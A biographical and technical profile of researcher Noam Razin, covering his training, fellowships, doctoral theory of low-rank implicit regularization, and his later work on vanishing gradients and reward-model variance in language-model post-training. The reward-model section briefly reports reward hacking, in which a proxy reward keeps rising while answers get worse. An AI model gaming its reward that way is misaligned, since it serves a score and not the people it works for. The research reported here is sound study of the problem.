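# Noam Razin: From Deep Learning Theory at Tel Aviv University to Language Model Post-Training at Princeton

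## Education, positions and honors

Noam Razin is a computer scientist who works on the theory of deep learning and the training of language models. He did his PhD at Tel Aviv University under Nadav Cohen from 2019 to 2024, then became a postdoctoral fellow at Princeton Language and Intelligence, a research initiative at Princeton University, hosted by Sanjeev Arora. His doctoral papers were mostly about why training tends to produce simple solutions. He has since studied post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, including how reinforcement learning can stall and how fine-tuning can have unintended effects.

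### Background: training a network and a language model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It might, for example, take a photograph and return the name of an animal. Training starts with random parameters, a collection of examples and a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the correct ones. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change with a slight change in each parameter, and shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the list of parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. When the gradient is close to zero, the parameters barely change, even if the network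 still performs badly.

Generalization is how well a network does on data outside its training examples, and researchers measure it on examples they have held back. It is odd that networks generalize at all, because they often have far more parameters than training examples. Countless settings of the parameters therefore fit the examples perfectly, much as countless curves pass through the same ten points, and most of those curves are useless for predicting an eleventh. Yet gradient descent tends to find settings that predict well. In his doctoral thesis, *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*, Razin (2024) counts this among the central mysteries of deep learning. The conventional explanation is implicit regularization, a tendency of gradient-based training to pick simple solutions even when the loss contains no term that rewards simplicity. It is difficult to define "simple" in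 a way that fits both what training does and what natural data are like.

A language model is a network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and generates text by drawing one token after another. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A model trained only to predict text can continue a document but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training is further training that makes it follow them more reliably. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good example answers and use gradient descent to raise the probability of those answers.

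Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgments instead of example answers. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. From many such choices, developers train a reward model, a second network that assigns a score r(x, y) to answer y for prompt x. In the usual formulation, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers train the reward model to produce the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most likely. The reward model then scores answers in place of the annotators. In the terms of *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), the language model is the agent and the reward model serves as its environment.

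The language model then trains on those scores, commonly with a policy gradient method. It generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the update shifts probability towards the answers that scored above average. Each step follows the average of (r(x, y) − b)∇log π(y|x) over the sampled answers, where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to answer y for prompt x, r(x, y) is that answer's score, and b is the average score for the prompt. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

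Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither the separate reward model nor the sampling. It trains the language model on the annotators' pairs themselves. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B the loss is

−log σ( β [ log(π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)) − log(π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)) ] ),

where π₀ is the model as it stood before this training and β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from it. The loss shrinks as the model comes to favour A over B more strongly than π₀ did.

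### Industry, Jerusalem and Tel Aviv, 2013–2024

Before university, Razin worked as a software engineer at Jive in Israel, from 2013 to 2015 according to his CV. He built the server side of a gamification module for a workplace collaboration tool. He then studied computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem from 2015 to 2018 and graduated summa cum laude, ranking first in a class of 283 with an average of 99.2 out of 100. He was also in Amirim, the university's undergraduate honors program.

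Razin joined Microsoft in Israel as a software engineer in 2017, a year before he finished his degree, and worked on the distributed systems that supplied product recommendations to Microsoft's stores. In 2019 he moved to a research internship there, using deep learning to recommend products from their pictures and descriptions. He stayed until 2020, by which time he had begun his doctorate.

His first publications come from this period. The earliest entry on his page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is a 2019 preprint on comparing sentences, with Oren Barkan as joint first author. The most accurate language models for that task process both sentences together, so comparing the items in a large catalog takes a separate run for every pair. Barkan, Razin and their colleagues trained a model that encodes each sentence only once to imitate one that processes them in pairs. A second paper,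 on a language model for product catalogs, followed in 2020 with Itzik Malkiel as first author. Razin's three US patents, which he dates to 2021 and 2022, cover related methods for scoring the similarity of sentences, recognizing several features of an item in a picture, and searching for an item like the one on screen but with one feature changed. Barkan and Noam Koenigstein are co-inventors on all three.

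Razin turned to theory under Nadav Cohen. According to Tel Aviv University's *Prof. Nadav Cohen*, Cohen became an assistant professor there in 2019, the year Razin began his PhD. Cohen had earned his doctorate at the Hebrew University in 2017 and spent the time in between at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He specializes in the "theoretical and algorithmic foundations of deep learning", according to Tel Aviv University's *Dr. Nadav Cohen*. Razin was his first graduate student, and credits him with teaching everything from research taste to technical and presentation skills. Cohen is the last author on seven of the thirteen conference papers in Razin's CV, and the two also wrote lecture notes on linear neural networks in 2024.

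At Tel Aviv, Razin also worked with Asaf Maman on the two papers that extended the study of implicit regularization to tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. Tom Verbin co-wrote a paper with him on graph neural networks, which process data in the form of points and links. Razin and Yotam Alexander shared first authorship of a 2024 paper on how controllers trained with policy gradient in a classical control problem behave from starting states not used in training. Alexander and Nimrod De La Vega had shared first authorship of an earlier paper with Razin, which used tools from quantum physics to characterize which data suit a common type of network. Razin's thesis, finished in August 2024, covers the tendency of trained networks toward low rank and the interactions that graph networks can represent. It does not include the control paper, the quantum paper or any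 of his work on language models.

Razin received three honors as a doctoral student. One was a fellowship from Tel Aviv University's Center for AI and Data Science, which opened in March 2021, according to the university's *Biennial Report*, and invited applications for the new fellowship that July. The university's *Excellence Fellowship program for PhD Students* (2021) describes four awards of up to three years. A committee chose the fellows for academic and research excellence, with special attention to the originality of their proposals, and had to give at least two of the places to students applying AI and data science to other fields. The university's *TAD Excellence Fellowship* (2021) lists Razin with three students from outside computer science, in life sciences, social sciences and management.

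In March 2022, Apple named Razin one of 15 Apple Scholars in AI/ML, in the category "Fundamentals of Machine Learning". The fellowship gives doctoral students funding, a mentor among Apple's researchers and internship opportunities. Apple selects scholars for innovative research, a record as thought leaders and collaborators, and commitment to their field. Two of the 15 were students at Israeli universities, according to Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *The Hebrew University Student Wins Prestigious Apple AI Fellowship* (2022). Razin's CV also lists the 2023 Deutsch Prize, which Tel Aviv University's School of Computer Science gives each year to a few of its research students for excellent achievements in studies and research, according to the university's *Levi wins the Deutsch Prize* (2023).

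Razin's internship at Apple had more influence on his later research. He spent it in 2023 at Apple Machine Learning Research in Cupertino, California, working on what his CV describes as optimization pitfalls in the reinforcement fine-tuning of language models. It led to a 2024 paper on vanishing gradients, with Razin as first author, Hattie Zhou as second and Etai Littwin as last. Zhou led another paper, with Razin among the co-authors, on which algorithms a Transformer (the standard architecture for language models) can learn well enough to handle longer inputs than it trained on. Preetum Nakkiran, Omid Saremi, Arwen Bradley and Joshua Susskind worked on both. These were his first papers on how language models learn, rather than on how to use them in retail.

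### Princeton, from 2024

Before moving to Princeton, Razin had given a talk to one of its machine learning groups every year from 2020 to 2023. Princeton Language and Intelligence (PLI) was about a year old when he arrived. It had held an introductory afternoon of short faculty talks on September 26, 2023, which Princeton University's *AI@Princeton* (2023) announced under three themes: how large AI models work, their effects on society, and their use in research across disciplines. Princeton University's *Princeton Language and Intelligence (PLI)* lists similar purposes for PLI: a better fundamental understanding of AI, its use in academic fields, and the study of its "safety, policy, and ethical implications".

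PLI was also meant to provide the hardware that experiments on large models need and few universities own. *Princeton Language and Intelligence initiative pushes the boundaries of large AI models* (Fuller-Wright, 2023) describes a plan to buy one of the biggest computer clusters in academia and to hire postdoctoral fellows, research scientists and engineers. By March 2024, the university had 300 Nvidia H100 processors for AI research across the campus (Princeton University, *AI at Princeton*, 2024). Razin holds one of the postdoctoral fellowships.

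Arora, who directs PLI, is a professor of computer science with a doctorate from Berkeley. Princeton University's page *Sanjeev Arora* describes his research interest as mathematical and conceptual understanding "to enable better and safer AI". He is Razin's host and has co-written three of the papers Razin has led since arriving. The first, on DPO, was also written with Sadhika Malladi, Adithya Bhaskar, Danqi Chen and Boris Hanin. The second, with Jason Lee and three others, examines what makes a reward model useful for training. The third, with Yong Lin and Jiarui Yao, examines why language models make poor judges when their own probabilities serve as the reward. Razin and Danqi Chen also worked on a 2025 study of forgetting during fine-tuning with Karthik Narasimhan and Howard Chen, the first author. Razin's Tel Aviv partnership continued with a paper on state space models, a type of network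 for sequences, written with Cohen, Alexander and Yonatan Slutzky and presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

Two Israeli awards, both intended largely to bring researchers back to Israel, supported Razin's move abroad. The Zuckerman program for Israelis with American postdocs offered five scholarships among eight universities in 2024–25, two of them for women. According to the University of Haifa's *Zuckerman Israeli Postdoctoral Program 2024-2025* (2024), a scholar receives $20,000 a year for up to two years on top of the American university's stipend, plus $5,000 a year for a trip home. The program expects scholars to return to the campus where they earned their doctorates and to find a faculty position in Israel. Cohen had also held a Zuckerman fellowship, in 2017.

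The second award came from VATAT, the Planning and Budgeting Committee of Israel's Council for Higher Education. Razin's CV lists it as a fellowship for outstanding postdoctoral scholars and does not specify the track. The committee had a track for his field, AI and data science. Its Hebrew rules for the 2024–25 cohort state that the aims were to help outstanding PhDs in those subjects train at research universities abroad and, in the long run, to enlarge the faculty in those subjects in Israel. Katalan (2024) told department heads at the Technion, in *The PBC's Fellowships for Postdoctoral Training Abroad for Outstanding Scholars*, that this track paid $60,000 a year, with a possible second year. Its conditions were stricter than Zuckerman's. Fellows had to undertake to apply for faculty posts in Israel, and anyone who met the criteria for such a post but chose not to return had to pay the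 money back.

The most recent honor in Razin's CV is from 2025, when the paper on language models as judges was runner-up for best paper at *Reliable ML from Unreliable Data*, a NeurIPS workshop where Razin was also an invited speaker. The paper has since appeared at ICLR 2026, another of the field's main conferences.

At Tel Aviv, Razin was a teaching assistant for a course on the foundations of deep learning from 2021 to 2023 and a guest lecturer in a research seminar for honors students until 2024. At Princeton, he has given guest lectures in the introductory reinforcement learning course and in a course on the fundamentals of deep learning. His CV lists 48 invited talks from 2020 to the start of 2026, at universities, mathematics workshops and company laboratories, including those of Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Intel and Bosch.

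In the latest record of his position, his homepage in May 2026, Razin still described himself as a postdoctoral fellow at Princeton and wrote that he was on the academic and industry job market for 2025/26.

### Stated aims

On his homepage, Razin says he combines mathematical analysis with systematic experiments to develop theories that "shed light on how modern AI works, identify potential failures", and lead to principled ways of making it more efficient, reliable and capable. Most of this was already in his thesis, where he hoped for a formal theory that would explain what experimenters observe and improve the "efficiency, reliability, and performance" of neural networks. He also complained there, but not on the homepage, that practitioners work largely by trial and error, which harms safety and robustness. The aim of identifying failures is new, and it matches the change in his subjects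 from a June 2022 talk on generalization "through the lens of implicit rank lowering" to a September 2025 talk on "understanding and overcoming pitfalls in language model alignment".

Razin lists four research interests in his CV: the fundamentals of artificial intelligence, alignment, deep learning theory and tensor analysis. In the literature on post-training, "alignment" means bringing a model's behaviour into line with human values and wishes, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* defines it this way. His own papers on the subject examine what a reward model must be like for training to work and how preference training can make a model less safe. He states research aims on his homepage and in his CV, but no position on AI policy.

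## Doctoral work: why trained networks favour low rank

Implicit regularization can't explain why oversized networks generalize until "simple" is defined precisely. When Razin began his doctorate, many theorists expected it to mean having a small norm, which measures the overall size of a vector or matrix. They already knew that in linear regression, gradient descent started from zero finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, the ordinary length of a vector, of all the solutions that fit the data. They hoped neural networks would behave the same way with some other norm, but in his thesis Razin argues for rank instead.

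### Two conjectures about matrix completion

Theorists often study the question through matrix completion, the task of filling in the hidden entries of a table of numbers from the visible ones. The visible entries act as the training set, and the error on the hidden entries measures generalization. Infinitely many tables agree with the visible entries, so the task requires a further assumption, usually that the table has low rank. For example, a table of film ratings has rank one if every rating is the product of one number for the viewer and one for the film. In a table of rank two, each rating is the sum of two such products.

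A matrix stretches space by different factors in different perpendicular directions. These factors are its singular values, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. Minimizing it is much easier than minimizing the rank and often gives the same matrix.

In matrix factorization, the learned matrix W is a product W₂W₁, and gradient descent adjusts both factors until W matches the visible entries. This amounts to training a two-layer linear network, which has no non-linear step between its layers. The factors are large enough to produce any matrix, so the set-up doesn't limit the rank. In 2017 Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues found that gradient descent still tends to produce low-rank matrices if it starts near zero and takes small steps. They conjectured that it finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, and proved this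 for a restricted class of problems.

Arora, Hu and colleagues, including Cohen, questioned the nuclear-norm explanation in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019). They completed random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and 10, using products of two, three or four factors. When few entries were visible, three or four factors recovered the hidden ones much more accurately than two. The nuclear norm could not account for this difference, because the 2017 proof for restricted problems extends to any number of factors. With few visible entries, training also did not reach the minimum nuclear norm, but found solutions with a lower effective rank, a smoothed version of rank. With many visible entries, the solution with the smallest nuclear norm also has the lowest rank, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

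Arora and colleagues then worked out how singular values change during training. With N factors, a singular value σ follows

dσ/dt = N · σ^(2 − 2/N) · γ,

where γ measures how strongly the loss pulls in the direction of that component of the matrix. Small singular values hardly move, while large ones speed up. If γ is the same for both, a singular value of 0.1 grows 10 times as fast as one of 0.01 when there are two factors, and about 32 times as fast when there are four. From a start near zero, the singular values therefore tend to rise one after another, and training can fit the data while most of them are still tiny. Arora and colleagues conjectured that no norm describes the outcome: for any norm, there is some set of visible entries on which training fails to minimize it.

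### The 2-by-2 example

Razin's first doctoral paper, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020), proved this conjecture and so settled a question posed by his advisor and his later host. The proof needed only a matrix with rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), where x is hidden and the other three entries are visible.

Minimizing a norm keeps x within bounds, and minimizing the nuclear norm requires x to be exactly 0, but getting close to rank one requires x to grow. No value of x gives a matrix of rank one, because the determinant is x·0 − 1·1 = −1 and a rank-one matrix has determinant 0. But the two singular values always multiply to 1, so as x grows, one of them grows and the other shrinks towards zero, which brings the matrix arbitrarily close to rank one. Effective rank measures this closeness. To compute it, one divides each singular value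 by their sum, takes the entropy of the resulting proportions and raises e to that power.

| Hidden entry x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | about 10.1 and 0.1 | about 10.2 | about 1.06 |

If the starting matrix has a positive determinant, training drives x towards infinity. The determinant cannot change sign during training, because a singular value would have to pass through zero, and by the growth law above, a singular value slows to a halt as it approaches zero. Suppose the matrix has rows (x, b) and (c, d) during training. A positive determinant means that xd is greater than bc. Training pushes b and c towards 1 and d towards 0, so the size of x has to exceed roughly 1/|d|. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors, so at a loss of 0.0001, the size of d is at most about 0.014 and the size of x is at least about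 70. The loss can approach zero but never reach it, because every exact solution has determinant −1.

The theorem puts this into a bound that holds for every norm at every time t:

‖W(t)‖ ≥ A/√ℓ(t) − B,

where ℓ(t) is the loss and the constants A and B depend only on the norm. Meanwhile, the distance from W(t) to the nearest matrix of rank at most one is no more than 3√2·√ℓ(t). This is stronger than the conjecture, which allowed a different set of visible entries for each norm. Here a single set rules out all of them, and every norm grows without limit instead of merely missing its minimum.

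With the usual random starts, the determinant is positive with probability 0.5, because reversing the sign of one row gives an equally likely matrix whose determinant has the opposite sign. Scaling the starting matrix closer to zero does not change the sign of its determinant. If training starts from a positive multiple of the identity matrix, the determinant is certain to be positive.

The proof assumes gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. The parameters then follow a smooth path, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), which is easier to analyse than a series of jumps. The proof also assumes a balanced start, in which neighbouring factors satisfy W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ. Small random starts satisfy this only approximately, but Razin and Cohen extended the theory to that case. A more serious gap is that the theorem describes what happens as the loss falls but does not guarantee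 that it falls to zero. They proved that it does for two factors starting from a small multiple of the identity, and relied on experiments for other cases.

The example also does not formally refute the nuclear-norm conjecture, which assumes that training settles on a limiting matrix, because here there is no such limit. But the result does not require infinite growth. If the observed 0 is replaced by a small number ε, the guaranteed growth is finite, and for any particular norm, a small enough ε still leaves the trained matrix's norm far above the minimum.

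One contrived matrix is enough to disprove a universal claim about norms, but it is weak evidence that rank is the right replacement. The growth law is stronger evidence for that. Razin and Cohen also wrote lecture notes on linear networks, subtitled "A Tale of Optimization and Generalization in Deep Learning".

### From matrices to convolutional networks

A linear network can compute only linear functions, so its tendency toward low rank might not carry over to the networks people use. Razin's next two papers on the subject extended the growth law to non-linear networks using tensors. Any predictor whose inputs take a limited number of values can be written as a tensor, a table with one axis per input. For example, a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs with two possible values each. A function that assigns a number to every such image is therefore a tensor with 10,000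 axes of length two, and the training examples are its known entries.

Razin, Maman and Cohen (2021), in *Implicit Regularization in Tensor Factorization*, built the tensor as a sum of components, each a product of one vector per axis. The tensor rank is the smallest number of components needed to form the tensor. A certain two-layer convolutional network computes this sum, with one channel per component. Its non-linear step multiplies values together, which is unusual in practice.

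They proved that, from a balanced start, the size of each component follows the same law as a singular value, with the number of axes in place of the number of factors. In one experiment, the tensor to be recovered had rank 5 and four axes of length 10, and 2,000 of its 10,000 entries were visible. The factorization had 1,000 components. When these started small enough, only five grew noticeably, and together they reproduced the tensor accurately.

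Proving that training minimizes tensor rank outright is harder. The theorem of Razin and colleagues requires the Huber loss (quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones), a balanced start, and one component that begins sufficiently larger than the others. If the start is also small enough, the learned tensor stays close to a path of rank-one tensors for as long as desired. If all such paths lead to the same rank-one solution, training reaches it too. However, the starting size must shrink exponentially with the time covered, which is far from how people train networks.

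Low rank can explain generalization only if low-rank predictors fit natural data. The same paper tests this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, collections of small pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing. The researchers reduced every pixel to black or white and, for each category, looked for a predictor that separates it from all the others. A rank-one predictor has about 1,570 adjustable numbers, compared with 60,000 training pictures. Rank-one predictors fit the real data accurately and also did well on unseen pictures. When the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced the pictures with noise, rank-one predictors did hardly better than a constant guess. The researchers used a separate numerical method to search for the best predictor at each rank, so this finding is about the data and not about training.

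The 2021 network has only two layers. *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Razin, Maman and Cohen, 2022) adds depth by arranging components in a tree, where each node combines the tensors from the nodes below it. This structure corresponds to a class of deep convolutional networks, again with multiplication as the non-linear step. The growth law holds at every node, so training tends to leave few large components anywhere in the tree. The proof of rank minimization is missing one step. It assumes that the larger of two components at a node stays at least as well aligned with the direction of steepest descent as the smaller one, which nobody has shown to hold throughout training.

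In these networks, the rank at a node measures how strongly the network can relate one region of a picture to the rest, so a network of low rank relies mostly on nearby pixels. Practitioners already knew that convolutional networks do badly when a task depends on relating distant parts of a picture, but they blamed the architecture and looked for a better one. If training is part of the cause, an extra term in the loss might help without any change to the network.

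Razin and colleagues designed such a term. If a network models no interaction between regions I and J of a picture, its output is a product g(I)·h(J). Changing the pixels in J can then only rescale or reverse the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels in I. At each training step, the method picks two separate regions I and J at random and replaces the pixels in J with pixels from another picture. It computes the gradient for I before and after the swap and penalizes the absolute cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The penalty is largest when the swap leaves the gradient pointing along the same line.

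They tried the penalty on ResNet18 and ResNet34, standard convolutional networks that do not meet the theory's assumptions. One task was to decide whether two small photographs, placed some distance apart on a black background, belong to the same class. The other, the Pathfinder benchmark, was to decide whether a dashed path connects two circles. As the photographs moved apart or the path got longer, accuracy under ordinary training fell to around 50%, no better than guessing. The penalty raised it substantially, and also helped networks that already used weight decay or dropout, two common regularizers. The tasks were built to need long-range dependencies, so the gain is little evidence of how the penalty would affect everyday image recognition. It does show that much of the failure came from training, since the same architecture did considerably better with the penalty.

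### Interactions in graph neural networks

The last part of the thesis is about what a network can represent, regardless of what training finds. Each layer of a graph neural network updates the description of every vertex (a point in the graph, such as an atom in a molecule) by combining the descriptions of its neighbours, the vertices connected to it by an edge. Researchers generally assumed that such networks model stronger interactions between parts of a graph that have more connections. Razin, Verbin and Cohen (2022) made this assumption precise and proved it in *On the Ability of Graph Neural Networks to Model Interactions Between Vertices*, published at NeurIPS 2023.

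Their measure of interaction is separation rank. Divide the vertices into a set I and the remaining vertices J. The separation rank of a function f is the smallest number R for which

f = g₁(I)·h₁(J) + … + g_R(I)·h_R(J).

The function xy has separation rank 1 with respect to x and y, so by this measure it models no interaction between them. The function x + y needs two terms, x·1 and 1·y, so it has separation rank 2.

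What limits the separation rank is the walk index. Take all the vertices that have an edge crossing between I and J. For a network with L layers, the walk index is the number of walks of L − 1 steps that start from those vertices, where a step may also stay in place. If the network makes one prediction for the whole graph and has D values in each vertex's description, then

log(separation rank) ≤ log D · (4 · walk index + 1).

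For almost all settings of the parameters there is also a lower bound. How nearly it matches depends on the graph.

The proof covers networks that combine neighbours by multiplication. To test common architectures, the researchers built graphs from two groups of 16 vertices, with every pair inside a group connected and a single edge between the groups. The vertices held patches of two Fashion-MNIST pictures, and the network had to decide whether both showed the same kind of item. In one dataset each group held one whole picture, so all the information had to cross a single edge. In the other, each group held half of each picture. For the three-layer networks in the experiment, the walk index between the pictures works out at 548 in the first arrangement and 8,258 in the second. All three architectures did better with the higher index:

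| Architecture | Training accuracy, low index | Training accuracy, high index | Test accuracy, low index | Test accuracy, high index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 70.4% | 81.4% | 52.7% | 66.2% |
| GAT | 82.8% | 88.5% | 69.6% | 72.1% |
| GIN | 83.2% | 94.2% | 53.7% | 64.8% |

The theorem also suggests which edges to remove when a graph is too large to process whole. For each edge, Razin and colleagues' algorithm, Walk Index Sparsification, calculates what the walk index between each vertex and the rest of the graph would be without that edge. It deletes the edge whose removal leaves the smallest of these indices as high as possible, then repeats. This is slow on large graphs. A faster version counts only one-step walks, so it needs only the number of neighbours of each vertex. It compares edges by the neighbour count of their less connected end and deletes the edge with the highest count.

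They compared Walk Index Sparsification with random deletion, a well-known method that preserves the graph's spectrum, and an adapted version of UGS, which uses labelled data to learn which edges to remove. On citation graphs with thousands to more than a million edges, it gave markedly higher test accuracy than all three. Unlike UGS, it needs no labels and no training on the full graph. The shortcut did about as well as the version with two-step walks. The researchers limited the comparison to graphs where edges matter, leaving out five datasets on which deleting every edge lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points.

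Physicists use separation rank to measure entanglement between particles. Razin's 2023 paper with Alexander and De La Vega also drew on quantum physics. It studied locally connected networks, which include convolutional networks.

### How far the theory reaches

The low-rank results are firmest under the least realistic training conditions, with very small steps and starting weights very close to zero. In the tensor experiments, the tendency of components to grow one by one weakened as the starting weights got larger. The non-linear networks in the proofs multiply values together, but most practical networks use other functions, for which the evidence in the doctoral papers is experimental.

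According to Razin, other researchers have since found a similar tendency towards low rank in further types of network, and some have used the analyses to design practical systems. For matrix factorization, Li and colleagues proved in 2021 that training searches greedily for low rank under certain conditions. However, Razin, Maman and Cohen acknowledge that Vardi and Shamir's results from the same year imply that training can minimize a complexity measure only approximately under certain conditions.

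Rank is also harder to use as a measure of simplicity in deeper networks. In the tree-shaped model, rank is a list of numbers, one for each part of the tree. Razin and colleagues proved that some problems have two solutions, each with the lower rank in a different part, so neither is simpler and "training finds the simplest solution" does not identify a single answer. Low rank went together with good predictions on MNIST, but the doctoral papers do not derive a practical network's test error from its rank.

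Razin's 2025 paper on state space models showed that implicit regularization leads to good generalization for many training sets, but that adding certain correctly labelled examples can distort it so badly that the model no longer generalizes.

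## Why reinforcement learning on language models can stall

Razin's doctoral papers mostly studied which solution training reaches. During his internship at Apple, he studied why reinforcement learning can leave a language model's answers to some prompts almost unchanged, even when they are very bad. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can happen when a prompt's likely answers all score about the same. Policy gradient methods learn by comparing answers, so they learn almost nothing from such a prompt.

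### The vanishing gradient

Take a prompt with two possible answers, a bad one with reward 0 and a good one with reward 1. A language model gives each answer a raw score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If z is the good answer's logit minus the bad one's, the probability of the good answer is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The expected reward is also p, and it rises with z at the rate

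dp/dz = p(1 − p).

This slope equals the reward variance. At p = 0.5 it is 0.25. At p = 0.0001 it is about 0.0001, roughly 2,500 times smaller, although the model has nearly everything left to learn. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the good answer avoids this problem because its loss, −log p, has slope −(1 − p), which is steepest when p is close to zero.

The 2023 theorem extends this to language models in general. For a prompt x with expected reward V(x),

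‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · s^(2/3),

where L is the length of the answer in tokens, s is the reward standard deviation, and γ measures how strongly the logits can respond to a change in the parameters. If s falls by a factor of 1,000, the upper limit on the gradient falls by a factor of 100. The expected reward does not appear on the right-hand side, so the gradient vanishes whether the likely answers are all excellent or all terrible. Theorists already knew that it vanishes when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, but language models rarely do that. They can easily spread their probability over thousands of different answers that are equally bad.

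Adam, the usual optimizer, does not solve the problem. It rescales the gradient of a whole batch of prompts, so a prompt with low reward variance still contributes little compared with the others. The theorem also covers PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, at the start of each iteration.

Razin and his colleagues looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets had many prompts with a near-zero reward standard deviation and a low average reward. In one of them, NarrativeQA, the model must answer a question about a passage, but the pretrained model often just continued the text, and its continuations all scored about equally badly. Across NarrativeQA prompts, the correlation between the initial standard deviation and the change in average reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning but only 0.05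 under SFT.

These correlations could instead arise because the model never samples a good answer. To rule this out, the researchers built classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the exact gradient. They first trained a model to spread its probability over several labels for each example. They then rewarded only one label per example, and for some examples it was not one of the labels the model had been trained on. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning made little progress on those examples, while SFT learned them quickly. For a simplified linear model, the researchers proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as 1/s², while the time SFT needs grows only as log(1/s).

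Three common remedies failed. On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached a training reward of 0.10, and none of the following raised it:

- a higher learning rate, which also enlarges the contribution of every other prompt
- a higher temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities
- an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability more widely.

The last two can produce a gradient, but with so many possible answers it is unlikely to point towards the good ones. A round of SFT before reinforcement learning raised the reward to 0.54. Even with only 40% of the usual SFT steps on 1% of the labelled inputs, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it achieved after full SFT. This suggests that SFT helps partly by making good answers likely enough for the scores to differ. The experiments did not include large models or reward models trained on human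 feedback.

Razin's other policy gradient study from this period, the 2024 control paper with Alexander, is closer to his doctoral work. It concerns implicit regularization in linear quadratic control, where a controller steers a system that follows linear equations to keep a quadratic cost low.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs it puts in the right order. At Princeton, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argued in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy is not enough, because it ignores the gaps between scores, which affect reward variance.

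Suppose a language model gives answers A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and A is better. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both are perfectly accurate, but the reward variance is 0.0001 under the first and 0.16 under the second, and the second pushes the language model towards A 40 times as hard. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would widen the gaps, but it would also amplify the noise in gradients estimated from samples. In preliminary tests, this scaling did not change the results.

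A small gradient at the start would not matter much if it grew quickly. The 2025 paper proves that it cannot: when the variance is low, the higher derivatives are small as well. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is therefore at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

with the variance measured on the training prompts before training. This limit applies both to the proxy reward used in training and to the ground truth reward that developers actually care about. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time 10 times as long.

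Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model, while a reward model that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly can make training fast if it scores one good answer far above the rest. Which reward model works best also depends on the language model being trained. A reward model that singles out one answer produces high variance for a language model that sometimes gives that answer and low variance for one that almost never does. These two results assume a separate adjustable logit for every possible answer, and the whole analysis assumes exact gradients, which nobody can compute for a real language model.

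To test the theory, the researchers took Pythia-2.8B after SFT on the AlpacaFarm dataset and trained it further on prompts from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset. They used the reward model ArmoRM as a proxy for the ground truth. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of answers from Pythia and UltraFeedback, and made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale.

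| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (ground truth) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the ground truth reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on a proxy could work better than training on the ground truth. With longer training, the gains from a proxy levelled off sooner and could reverse through reward hacking, where the proxy reward keeps rising while the answers get worse.

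After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in proxy reward and 0.83 with the increase in ground truth reward. Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers had a correlation of −0.51 with the increase in ground truth reward, and the average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with it, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about accuracy in general.

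A second experiment used four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters to train language models from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families. The reward model that produced the largest gain in ground truth reward differed between language models. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest score of the four on the RewardBench benchmark, gave the highest variance and the largest gain in proxy reward for every language model, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in ground truth reward. High variance speeds up training towards outputs that the reward model scores highly, even when those scores are wrong.

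Accuracy matters more for other uses of a reward model, such as best-of-N sampling, where the language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. The choice depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

### Errors that help

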